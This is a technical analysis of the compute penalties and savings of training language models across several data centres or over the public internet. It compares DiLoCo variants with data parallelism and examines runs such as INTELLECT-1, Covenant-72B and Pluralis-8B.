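The calculation assumes that loss keeps falling at the same rate as models grow, but the rate seems to slow in the largest models that Charles and colleagues trained. Their fitted curve predicts a loss of about 2.02 for a 10-billion-parameter model under plain data parallelism, but the actual loss was 2.09. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, loss fell only about 70% as fast as the curve predicts. Using that slower rate raises p for four replicas at 10 billion parameters from 1.06 to 1.09. Some of the shortfall may come from the training settings, which were predicted rather than tuned at that size.

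A more basic reason to expect a flatter curve is that text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model would have some loss, and real models can only approach that floor. Thérien and colleagues fitted curves to models of up to 1.76 billion parameters and checked them against models of 3.1 billion. A simple power law missed the actual losses by 5.6% on average, compared with 1.1% for a curve with a floor. Their final fit puts the floor at 1.711. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives a similar floor of 1.73 for models trained with AdamW.

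With a floor, c, the conversion becomes

p = ((L dispersed − c) ÷ (L colocated − c))^(1/b)

where b is the rate at which the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with compute. Thérien and colleagues estimate b at 0.195 for AdamW. With their values, a 1% gap in loss corresponds to 13% more compute when the colocated loss is 3.0, 17% when it is 2.5 and 41% when it is 2.0. The simpler formula gives 23% each time.

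These values can't simply replace the ones in the table, because the floor depends on the text and on how the developers split it into tokens. Thérien and colleagues also think their own floor is probably too high. Even so, the simple conversion probably overstates the penalty for small models and understates it for large ones, so p would fall more slowly with size than it does in the table. For a leading model, whose loss is already close to the floor, a gap of a few tenths of a per cent could be expensive.

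Gaps that small are also hard to measure. Charles and colleagues trained the single-replica version of DiLoCo twice at 10 billion parameters, changing only how they predicted the settings. The runs finished at 2.103 and 2.086. Under the simple conversion, that difference is worth 19% of the compute, much more than the 6% penalty for four replicas or the 4% gain for two. Plain data parallelism had only one run at that size, so its result could be off by a similar amount. The results from the large models are good evidence that the penalty is small with two or four replicas, but not enough to establish whether two replicas beat one cluster.

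The 25% penalty for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters is more reliable, because the team tuned both methods at that size and the penalty declines steadily across seven model sizes. It is less certain that the decline is a general rule. Thérien and colleagues, who tuned their models slightly differently, found a consistent improvement with size at 16 replicas but not at every smaller number of replicas, and they could not explain the difference.

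The loss gap has to be measured between two trained models, because fitted curves are too imprecise to predict it. When Charles and colleagues used smaller models to predict losses at 2.4 billion parameters, they were off by about 1.2% on average, which is as large as the whole eight-replica gap. A fitted curve can still be used to convert that gap into compute.

Models with equal loss may also differ in other ways. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most comparisons measure only loss or perplexity, and that researchers have done little to test how DiLoCo models perform on practical tasks after fine-tuning. If these models perform worse at the same loss, every value of p in the table is too low.

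### Which colocated run is the right comparison?

The most serious objection to these figures is that the baseline, plain data parallelism, may be too weak. DiLoCo with a single replica saves no communication, because there are no other replicas to synchronize with. It differs from plain data parallelism only in applying an outer momentum step every 30 steps. In the tuned experiments of Charles and colleagues, it reached a lower loss than plain data parallelism at every model size. At 2.4 billion parameters, its loss was 2.317, compared with 2.326 for plain data parallelism, a difference equivalent to about 8% of the compute.

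DiLoCo combines a better optimiser with a dispersal penalty, and comparing it with plain data parallelism measures both effects together. A developer with one cluster can also use the better optimiser. Changing the baseline from data parallelism to single-replica DiLoCo raises p at 2.4 billion parameters from 0.97 to 1.06 for two replicas and from 1.25 to 1.36 for eight. At 10 billion parameters, it raises p from 1.06 to 1.11 for four replicas. From the same results, Epoch AI equates the move from one replica to eight with a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. The conversion here gives about the same figure at 550 million parameters and a lower one for larger models.

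The optimiser's share of the benefit may be larger than 8%. In *SNOO*, Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025) tested the single-replica method at Meta and found that colocated runs with ordinary AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.69 times as much compute to match it, for models of up to 1 billion parameters. In larger runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, the factor was 1.5 to 2.5. They used one learning rate and one batch size for every AdamW baseline in the smaller tests, which may have favoured the new method, but they tuned both methods separately in the larger runs. Multiplying these factors by the values of p from Charles and colleagues would be wrong, because DiLoCo with several replicas would have had much of the same benefit in Meta's setting. The relevant comparison is between several replicas and one in the same experiment. Kallusky and colleagues made that comparison and found that DiLoCo performed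 best with one replica.

The choice of inner optimiser makes an even bigger difference. Belilovsky and colleagues replaced AdamW with several newer optimisers in both the replicas and the colocated baseline. The table shows their losses for the 512-million-parameter model, together with p under the simple conversion. The last column compares every eight-replica run with the best colocated run, which used SOAP.

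| Optimiser | Colocated loss | Loss with 8 replicas | p against the same optimiser | p against colocated SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 1.42 | 2.78 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Comparing dispersed and colocated runs that use the same optimiser can hide the extra compute that dispersal requires. With SPlus, eight replicas exactly match the loss of a colocated run, but anyone with a single cluster could use SOAP and reach that loss with about a third less compute.

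The largest values in the last column are probably too high. They imply that SOAP is nearly twice as efficient as AdamW on a single cluster, while *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports an advantage of about 1.4 times for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Even that figure depends on tuning, since Muon's advantage over AdamW fell below 1.1 times at the largest size under a cruder rule for adjusting the settings to model size. A floor in the loss curve would also lower the high values.

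The fairest way to measure the cost of dispersal is to compare the best dispersed method with the best colocated one. In this experiment both use SOAP, and the penalty for eight replicas is about 14%. The true penalty could be somewhat higher, because the colocated SOAP run did not use outer momentum, which also improves training on a single cluster.

DiLoCo compares better with plain data parallelism at larger batch sizes, because its results hardly worsen as batches grow, while those of plain data parallelism worsen quickly. Charles and colleagues let each method use its best batch size, but a developer in a hurry may want a much larger batch, because it spreads each step over more chips and shortens the run. With large enough batches, even DiLoCo with eight replicas beats plain data parallelism, and p falls below 1. But single-replica DiLoCo also tolerates large batches, so a developer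 with one big cluster can get the same advantage without dispersing the run.

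## What does it cost to split a run across a few large data centres?

A company that trains one model across a few of its own sites loses very little efficiency. It can lay enough fibre to exchange gradients at every step, which keeps the learning penalty at exactly 1. Or it can use a method such as DiLoCo over slower links. With two to four replicas, this adds between zero and about 10% to the chip-hours. In very large runs, splitting the chips into separate groups can save chip-hours, because a broken machine stops only its own group.

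### Paying for fibre instead of accepting drift

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines an extreme case, a training run that draws 10 gigawatts, which is more than the largest US power plant can supply. Its scenario places data centres near 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. About 3.7 million chips would run for 100 days and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the compute of the largest training run at the time.

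The sites would use plain data parallelism, so the question is whether an exchange at every step would take too long:

1. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that batches can reach about 1.1 billion tokens before larger ones bring sharply diminishing returns. That makes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.
2. At 16 bits per number, one gradient comes to about 1.15 quadrillion bits. A link of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second would carry it in 190 milliseconds.
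3. The signal also needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Each exchange therefore takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of the time a step takes.

Even if the chips waited through every exchange, the run would last at most five days longer. The replicas stay identical, so p is 1, and the cost multiplier K is no more than 1.05.

The fibre would cost about $290 million to buy and lay, and the switches another $120 million. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, and the servers inside them $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total.

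Low-communication methods could save little of that cost. Digging accounts for about $256 million, and a trench costs the same however much data its cables carry. A method that needed only a hundredth of the bandwidth would save at most about $150 million. If it also raised the learning penalty by 1%, the company would need 1% more servers to finish on time, at a cost of $1.5 billion, roughly ten times the maximum saving.

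The estimate leaves out the risk of links failing, the more complicated software, and the need for permits in many states. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get the power. But US grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts, and larger requests take even longer.

### Training over slower links

A company may also want to use sites it has not yet joined with dedicated fibre. Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth this would take for two large models, DeepSeek-V3 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The table gives the gigabits per second needed to keep the chips computing 50% or 95% of the time.

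| Method | Llama 3, 50% | Llama 3, 95% | DeepSeek-V3, 50% | DeepSeek-V3, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 127 | 324 | 324 | 687 |
| DiLoCo, H = 10 | 19 | 184 | 49 | 391 |
| DiLoCo, H = 50 | 3.6 | 60 | 7.5 | 127 |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 2.0 | 34 | 4.3 | 72 |
| DiLoCo, H = 300 | 0.7 | 13 | 1.7 | 28 |

For Llama 3 at 50% utilisation, synchronising every 100 steps cuts the required bandwidth more than 60-fold. But running at 50% utilisation doubles the chip-hours, which nobody with billions of dollars in chips would accept. At 95% utilisation, the reduction in bandwidth is only about tenfold.

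It shrinks because ordinary DiLoCo stops training during an exchange. A step of the simulated Llama 3 run takes 26 seconds, so 100 steps take about 43 minutes. The exchange can last another 43 minutes at 50% utilisation, but only a little over two minutes at 95%.

Methods that keep training during the exchange largely avoid this problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives simulated figures for a model with 5 billion parameters trained across eight data centres, with one-second steps. For 50% utilisation, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 1.0 gigabit per second and data parallelism needs 85. The figures are 3.3 and 198 for 95% utilisation, and 3.8 and 391 for 99%. Rounding the exchanged values to 4 bits lowers Decoupled DiLoCo's requirement for 99% utilisation to 0.94 gigabits per second.

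Fairly ordinary links can therefore support high utilisation, which leaves p as the main reason K exceeds 1. For four replicas at 10 billion parameters and H = 30, the losses that Charles and colleagues measured imply a p of 1.06 to 1.11, depending on the colocated baseline. At 99% utilisation, K would be between 1.07 and 1.12. With two replicas, K would be close to 1.

Even data parallelism needs little bandwidth compared with what dedicated fibre can carry. In Epoch AI's design, each pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, and a single channel would exceed every figure in the table.

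Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model over slow links between four regions of the United States, as Douillard reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), the company's announcement of the method. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. Three of the eight replicas were in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest.

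Google's 20-fold speed-up is relative to data parallelism over the same slow links. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. A more useful baseline for K is Decoupled DiLoCo with all eight replicas in one data centre. The dispersed run was about as fast, so distance added almost no time. The team gives no losses for the dispersed run, so we can't tell how well the model learned.

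### When machines fail

Colocated runs lose time too, and they lose more as they grow. In ordinary synchronous training, one broken chip stops all the others until the run restarts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that with 100,000 chips at Meta, something fails about every 18 minutes and a restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training.

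Decoupled DiLoCo limits the damage from a chip failure to one replica. To measure the benefit, it trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text and images, using eight replicas that synchronised each fragment every 24 steps. It simulated failures in clusters with far more chips than the real run used. Each simulated chip failed once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million would lose one every 26 seconds. Each simulated failure removed a matching share of the real run's batch.

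The table shows simulated goodput, the share of chip time that went into useful training. An "elastic" system drops broken chips and, after a short pause, continues with the rest.

| System | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism, elastic | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 94% | 88% | 70% | 54% |
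| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 replicas | 96% | 93% | 82% | 73% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |

With 1.2 million chips, goodput was 88% for eight replicas and 58% for elastic data parallelism. The same amount of useful training would then take about a third fewer chip-hours, and if the replicas learned equally well, K would be 0.66. (The chart in Google's announcement compares the 88% with the 27% of the system that isn't elastic, which makes the gain look larger.)

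Real chips seem to fail less often than the simulated ones. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports about 47,000 chip-hours between interruptions while Meta trained its Muse Wonder models, and more than 54,000 after later repairs. Each simulated chip failed on average once a year, or every 8,760 hours, which is over five times as often. At Meta's rate during training, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would stop about as often as one with 220,000 simulated chips. Around that size, elastic data parallelism has a goodput of 80–88% and eight replicas have 96–98%. The saving from using eight replicas therefore falls from a third to between 10% and 17%.

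A colocated run can also isolate failures without letting its replicas' weights diverge. Salpekar and colleagues divided about 100,000 chips in neighbouring buildings into replicas that fail and recover separately, while the healthy replicas keep exchanging gradients at every step. This cut the stall after each failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. In a test with 256 chips, they found no significant harm to the model.

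So most of Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage comes from dividing the chips into groups, which can all be in the same data centre. The K of 0.66 is relative to a colocated run that handles failures badly. Meta's synchronous pre-training runs already had a goodput above 85%, so even perfect goodput would have saved less than 15% of their chip-hours.

Looser coordination also copes better with chips of different speeds, which matters more when a company has several sites, since these may hold different generations of chips. Google's team ran four replicas on one generation and four on another, with the slowest 18% behind the fastest, and then added random variation in speed. When every merge waited for all eight replicas, goodput was 84%. When the system waited only briefly for slower replicas, goodput rose to 100% and test scores stayed about the same. Without that short wait, the average score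 on image tasks fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

### Is the finished model as good?

These savings matter only if the dispersed run doesn't produce a worse model. In the 5-billion-parameter experiment with 1.2 million simulated chips, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on seven text benchmarks and 58.6 on seven image benchmarks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data parallelism.

Other comparisons by the same team, run without failures, had mixed results. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo was 0.2 points ahead on text and 0.9 behind on images. At 2 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion training tokens, it was 0.4 points ahead on text and 1.5 ahead on images.

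Benchmark averages are too coarse to rule out a small learning penalty, however. Training the 2-billion-parameter model with data parallelism on ten times as much text raised its average text score by 6.7 points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, a 10% penalty would lower the average by only about 0.3 points, no more than the differences between these runs. The results rule out a large penalty, but the losses that Charles and colleagues measured are better evidence about a small one.

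The good scores also depend on a change to how the replicas' updates are combined. The replicas' pseudo-gradients point in nearly perpendicular directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. With eight of equal length, the average is about a third as long as each. Google's team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model, which keeps the update at full size. For a 2-billion-parameter model with eight replicas, this raised the average image score from 34.2 to 37.6 and hardly changed the text score.

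Developers normally follow this first stage, pre-training, with post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions. Google's team gave its 5-billion-parameter models a light version of this and tested them again:

| Pre-training method | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Multilingual knowledge | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
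| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

The only sign of harm is the drop on MMLU-Pro from 21.4 to 18.6. It may be chance, since each row has only one model and the two DiLoCo models differ by nearly seven points in maths. But both score about three points lower on MMLU-Pro, so the drop is worth testing again with more models.

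Acker and colleagues found much worse results in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* They trained a model with about 550 million parameters using nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. Eight workers synchronised every 100 steps during pre-training. After pre-training, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a general benchmark, compared with 0.207 for the data-parallel model. After fine-tuning, the two models took MMLU, a four-option knowledge test. The DiLoCo model answered 24.7% of the questions correctly, which is no better than guessing, and the data-parallel model answered 33.0% correctly.

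Acker and colleagues also tried using DiLoCo only for pre-training and data parallelism for the later stages. The score was no better, at 24.5%. They suspect that the workers come to represent text in different ways, so the averaged model still predicts text well but adapts badly to new tasks. If so, estimates of K based on loss are too low.

Google's team replies that the nanochat model was already worse after pre-training, and that post-training does not close such gaps. The losses support this. Acker and colleagues report a gap of roughly 0.15 to 0.20, whereas Charles and colleagues found one of 0.045 for a model of the same size, also with eight replicas. At the data-parallel loss of 2.65 that Charles and colleagues report, a gap of 0.15 to 0.20 would be equivalent to a three- to fivefold difference in compute. A model that far behind might well fine-tune badly whichever method had produced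 it.

Poor tuning may explain some of the gap. Acker and colleagues based their settings on those of Charles and colleagues, who had tuned DiLoCo with AdamW and H = 30, but the nanochat runs used a mixture of AdamW and Muon, with H = 100. They also used a small model, many replicas and a long interval between synchronisations, all of which tend to raise the penalty. A company with a few large sites would train a much bigger model with fewer replicas, and could afford to tune the settings first. The nanochat result suggests that DiLoCo's penalty stays small only when developers set it up well.

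### What large companies do across sites

The companies that have described their systems mostly buy fast links and keep their replicas identical. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings. NVIDIA tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio has hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings, and Lee and colleagues say that about a million will eventually work in lockstep. It is a single campus with a fast network, so a run there is closer to a colocated run than a dispersed one. But distance already affects the design of Meta's clusters. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack, so each replica stays inside one building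 and only gradients are exchanged between buildings.

The distances between linked data centres are growing. Microsoft plans a network for training across several regions. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join clusters in different regions, because single data centres can't power and cool enough chips. Companies without their own sites can rent something similar on a smaller scale. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart and presents them to customers as one cluster.

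Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to use dispersed clusters for runs above 10 gigawatts. It expects each site in such a cluster to draw between hundreds of megawatts and a few gigawatts. Few data centres had reached even 100 megawatts in 2023.

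## What have training runs over the public internet cost?

Among runs with enough published data to estimate it, training language models over the public internet has taken roughly 1.2 to 1.9 times the chip-hours of training on a comparable cluster. The true cost multipliers (K) are probably higher, because this range covers only waiting and unused work. It excludes the learning penalty (p), which no project has fully measured for pre-training.

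| Run | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | K if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1.2 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | unknown |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1.5 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1.6 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 1.9 |

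### INTELLECT-1: mostly waiting

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024. Thirty contributors lent servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, and between 4 and 14 servers trained at any one time. Each server held a full replica, ran DiLoCo with H = 100 and rounded its pseudo-gradients to 8 bits. A round of 100 steps took about 38 minutes wherever the servers were, but the exchange that followed took longer as the network stretched, as Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, show:

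| Location of servers | Median exchange | Utilisation (U) | Share of chips' top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, no exchange | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The last two columns fall in the same proportion, so waiting for the network explains nearly all of the lost speed. With servers on three continents, K was about 1.2 if p was 1. The medians slightly understate the time lost, because some exchanges took twice as long as usual. Using the average global exchange time of about 10 minutes instead lowers U to 79% and raises K to nearly 1.3. Lidin and colleagues use 8.3 minutes and get a U of 82%.

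New servers added a smaller overhead. Whenever one joined, all the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the current weights. With a server joining every few days, these pauses took up about 1% of the run. Training could have continued during the copying, but the new servers' loss then jumped for their first few steps, so the team chose the safer method of pausing. Once, 4 of 12 servers dropped out at the same time, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model, losing the work done since. Redundancy (r) was therefore slightly above 1, but nobody has published a figure.

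The learning penalty is much harder to estimate. It was probably above the 1.06 found for four replicas at this size, because INTELLECT-1 usually had more replicas and its exchanges were more than three times as far apart.

INTELLECT-1's benchmark scores don't show how much training over the public internet hurt its performance. Meta trained LLaMA-7B on the same number of tokens with about 70% of the compute. INTELLECT-1 scored higher than LLaMA-7B on MMLU, a knowledge test (37.5 to 35.1), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (72.3 to 78.2). Educational web pages made up over half of INTELLECT-1's training text and code made up a fifth, a mix that probably helps more with exam questions than with everyday situations.

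### Consilience: weak scores without a clear cause

Nous Research trained Consilience on Psyche, its network for pooling chips, using the DeMo optimiser. The run used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but Consilience scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues gave both models. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing.

Nous Research hasn't explained these scores directly. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, it describes the run as a test of whether training over the internet works at this size, and announces a move "from provability to performance". The first planned step it lists is a series of experiments to find a better mix of training data. The Psyche Foundation has since published several 4-billion-parameter models whose names look like combinations of datasets, which fits that plan. The developers seem to blame the data for the scores, or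 at least to think it's the easiest thing to improve.

A rough calculation suggests that DeMo alone doesn't explain Consilience's weak result. Sarfi and colleagues compared DeMo with colocated AdamW in a 512-million-parameter model, and under the simple conversion from loss to compute, the gap they found is equivalent to training with 2.9 times less compute. If Consilience had the same reduction, its effective compute was still about 10^23 FLOP. That is well above the 6 × 10^22 FLOP used to train INTELLECT-1, even before accounting for the reduction from INTELLECT-1's own method. To account for the result, DeMo would have to be far more harmful at 40 billion parameters than at half a billion. That's possible, since the published tests of DeMo stop at about a billion parameters, but poor data or some other fault in the training recipe seems more likely.

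Utilisation for Consilience is also unknown. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* puts the time spent compressing and decompressing messages at under 1% of training time, but that figure doesn't include time spent waiting for messages to arrive.

Nous Research later ran the kind of comparison that Consilience lacked, but only for post-training. It trained an existing 36-billion-parameter model into Hermes 4.3 twice, once on a conventional cluster with AdamW and once on 24 Psyche nodes in scattered data centres. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the transfers on Psyche finished entirely in the background, so the two runs were equally fast, and that the Psyche version scored higher on a set of tests. That suggests a K of about 1 for this job. But the two versions used different optimisers, and post-training changes a model much less than pre-training does, so replicas have less chance to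 drift apart.

### Covenant-72B: little waiting, much unused work

Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, is the largest of these runs by compute. Anyone with the required eight B200 chips could join as a "peer", without the organisers' approval, and earn cryptocurrency for useful work. The run used SparseLoCo, whose short messages kept each exchange to 70 seconds. Each round also included 20 minutes of computing, which gives a U of 94.5%. INTELLECT-1's exchanges took about seven times as long, although its model was one-seventh the size.

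That utilisation figure covers only the peers whose work went into the model. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, but only 16.9 had their updates used, so r is 24.4 ÷ 16.9 = 1.44. With U at 94.5%, unused work cost about eight times as much as waiting did, and K is 1.44 ÷ 0.945 = 1.53 even if the replicas learned as efficiently as a cluster.

Some of this redundancy was deliberate. The organisers capped each round at 20 contributions and set the rewards to keep slightly more peers active than needed, so that a replacement was ready whenever one dropped out. The rest arose because the peers were strangers whose work had to be checked. A program called a validator tested a sample of the updates by applying each one to the model and checking whether the loss fell. It also checked whether an update helped more on the text assigned to that peer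 than on other text, as it should if the peer had trained honestly. The work of peers that failed these checks or ranked too low went unused.

However, not every rejected peer had been training. Some may have copied another peer's update, which takes hardly any computing. If half of the unused peers did that, r falls to about 1.2. But r would be higher if it included the validator's own chips and the peers that computed an update but failed to submit it. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, an early progress report from the project under its former name, mentions correcting its token count for failed uploads.

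The 94.5% may also be too high, because it counts the whole 20-minute window as computing time, even if the chips were idle for part of it. In each round a peer took 30 training steps, each on a batch of 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, for a total of 11.8 million tokens. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Each of the peer's eight chips therefore averaged some 530 trillion operations per second over the 20 minutes, about a quarter of a B200's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. INTELLECT-1's chips reached 43% of their rated speed between exchanges. Slow software could explain the difference, and it would slow a colocated run just as much. But the chips may instead have finished their 30 steps early and sat idle until the window closed.

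Irregular participation also affected learning. Because fewer peers took part than planned, the organisers extended the run by holding the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps in the middle. When the loss stopped improving late in training, they cut the size of the outer updates by about a third so that it would fall again. A developer with its own cluster can plan these settings around a known number of chips.

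Redundancy also adds to the operations that a regulator might count. If every unused peer trained honestly, the network performed about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, of which 4.8 × 10^23 contributed to the model. Both figures are far below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### Why benchmark scores can't supply the learning penalty

Covenant-72B has no counterpart trained on colocated hardware, so the nearest comparisons are with models of similar size that other developers trained on ordinary clusters. Lidin and colleagues tested two, K2 from the open-source project LLM360 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, under the same conditions as Covenant-72B. The table shows results from four of the seven tests and the average of all seven.

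| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
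| Average of seven tests | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B matched K2's average score with 13% less compute. Taken at face value, that would put p below 0.9 and make training over the internet more efficient than training on a cluster. Covenant-72B used 43% less compute than LLaMA-2-70B and scored nearly two points lower on average, so p could be above or below 1 in that comparison, depending on how fast scores rise with compute.

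The main reason to distrust both comparisons is that the models learned from different text. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Covenant-72B learned mostly from DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages published in 2024, after much work on which pages teach a model most. It then finished on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, about a quarter of it instructions and answers. Better data lets a model reach a given score with less compute, so it can hide a learning penalty. Worse data can make the penalty look much larger than it is, as happened with Consilience if its data was indeed the problem.

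The scores are also uneven. Covenant-72B did better than K2 on science and knowledge questions and worse on common sense. After fine-tuning, it beat K2 on competition mathematics (26.3 to 19.1) but scored well below it on school mathematics (63.9 to 79.0) and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0 to 69.8). A learning penalty would probably lower all the scores together. Lidin and colleagues attribute most of the differences to data and training recipes, and concede that the comparison is not fully controlled.

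The scores do rule out a very large compute penalty. If Covenant-72B had needed ten times the usual compute, better data would have had to offset nearly all of the difference.

Small experiments give a more direct estimate. In the 512-million-parameter tests with eight replicas and H = 15, the gap between SparseLoCo and colocated AdamW is equivalent to about 8% of the compute. That would raise K for Covenant-72B from 1.53 to 1.65. But the real run had twice as many replicas, synchronized half as often and sent about half the share of values. Its model was also 140 times larger, which probably helps. The combined effect of these differences is unknown.

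### Pluralis-8B: one model across many home-grade chips

Covenant-72B's entry requirement excludes nearly everyone. Pluralis Research instead split its model into seven consecutive stages, so a contributor needed only one graphics card that could hold a single stage. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting run, which lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. The run used the compressed activations of Protocol Models, and the replicas of each stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps while training continued. In total, 330 contributor nodes took part, about 60 at a time. Pluralis ran another 44 itself, including all of those for the first and last stages.

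The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated chip capacity as a cluster of H100 chips training Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. This figure combines U and r because the capacity includes every participating chip, even when idle. The figure implies a K of about 1.6 before any learning penalty.

Much of the loss came from spare capacity in the middle of the pipeline. A pipeline moves at the speed of its slowest stage, so losing a few contributors from one stage can slow the whole run. Pluralis-8B therefore kept more chips in its five middle stages than those stages needed. Those chips were busy only 42–50% of the time, compared with 81–87% in the first and last stages. Avraham and colleagues warn that this measure is unreliable for contributors with poor connections, but the gap is large. Covenant-72B also kept spare capacity, in the form of extra peers whose updates it discarded.

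Turnover also took up contributors' time. A new node first spent 400 steps updating its weights from other nodes' averages, then 100 steps processing text that didn't count towards the batch. Each step took about 49 seconds, so a new node contributed nothing for nearly seven hours. Nodes joined 669 times, and if they completed this warm-up every time, it used around 9% of the contributors' time.

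Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster, for 27,000 of the run's 60,000 steps. Its loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's, so unreliable nodes harmed learning slightly. But the reference model used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm from those two methods. To measure all of p, Pluralis would have had to train a third model on a dedicated cluster without either method.

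### Larger runs since Covenant-72B

No training run over the internet since March 2026 appears to have used more compute than Covenant-72B. Orion-100B, from the startup Macrocosmos, has more parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used roughly a hundredth of INTELLECT-1's compute.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* is more informative about speed than about learning. The team split the model into 16 stages with three replicas of each, using 48 older A100 chips in five US data centres. While training, the system ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. It also stopped for 22 minutes after every 100 minutes of training to combine the replicas, so it trained for 82% of the time. Together, these losses reduced its speed to 53% of a colocated run's, or a K of about 1.9.

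Cruz expects that synchronising every 100 steps instead of every 10 would raise the 82% to 98% without hurting the model. The arithmetic is right, and the increase would lower K to about 1.6. But it is doubtful that the model would be unharmed, because longer intervals have generally increased the learning penalty in controlled tests. A run of 1.1 billion tokens is too short to show whether this model would be an exception.

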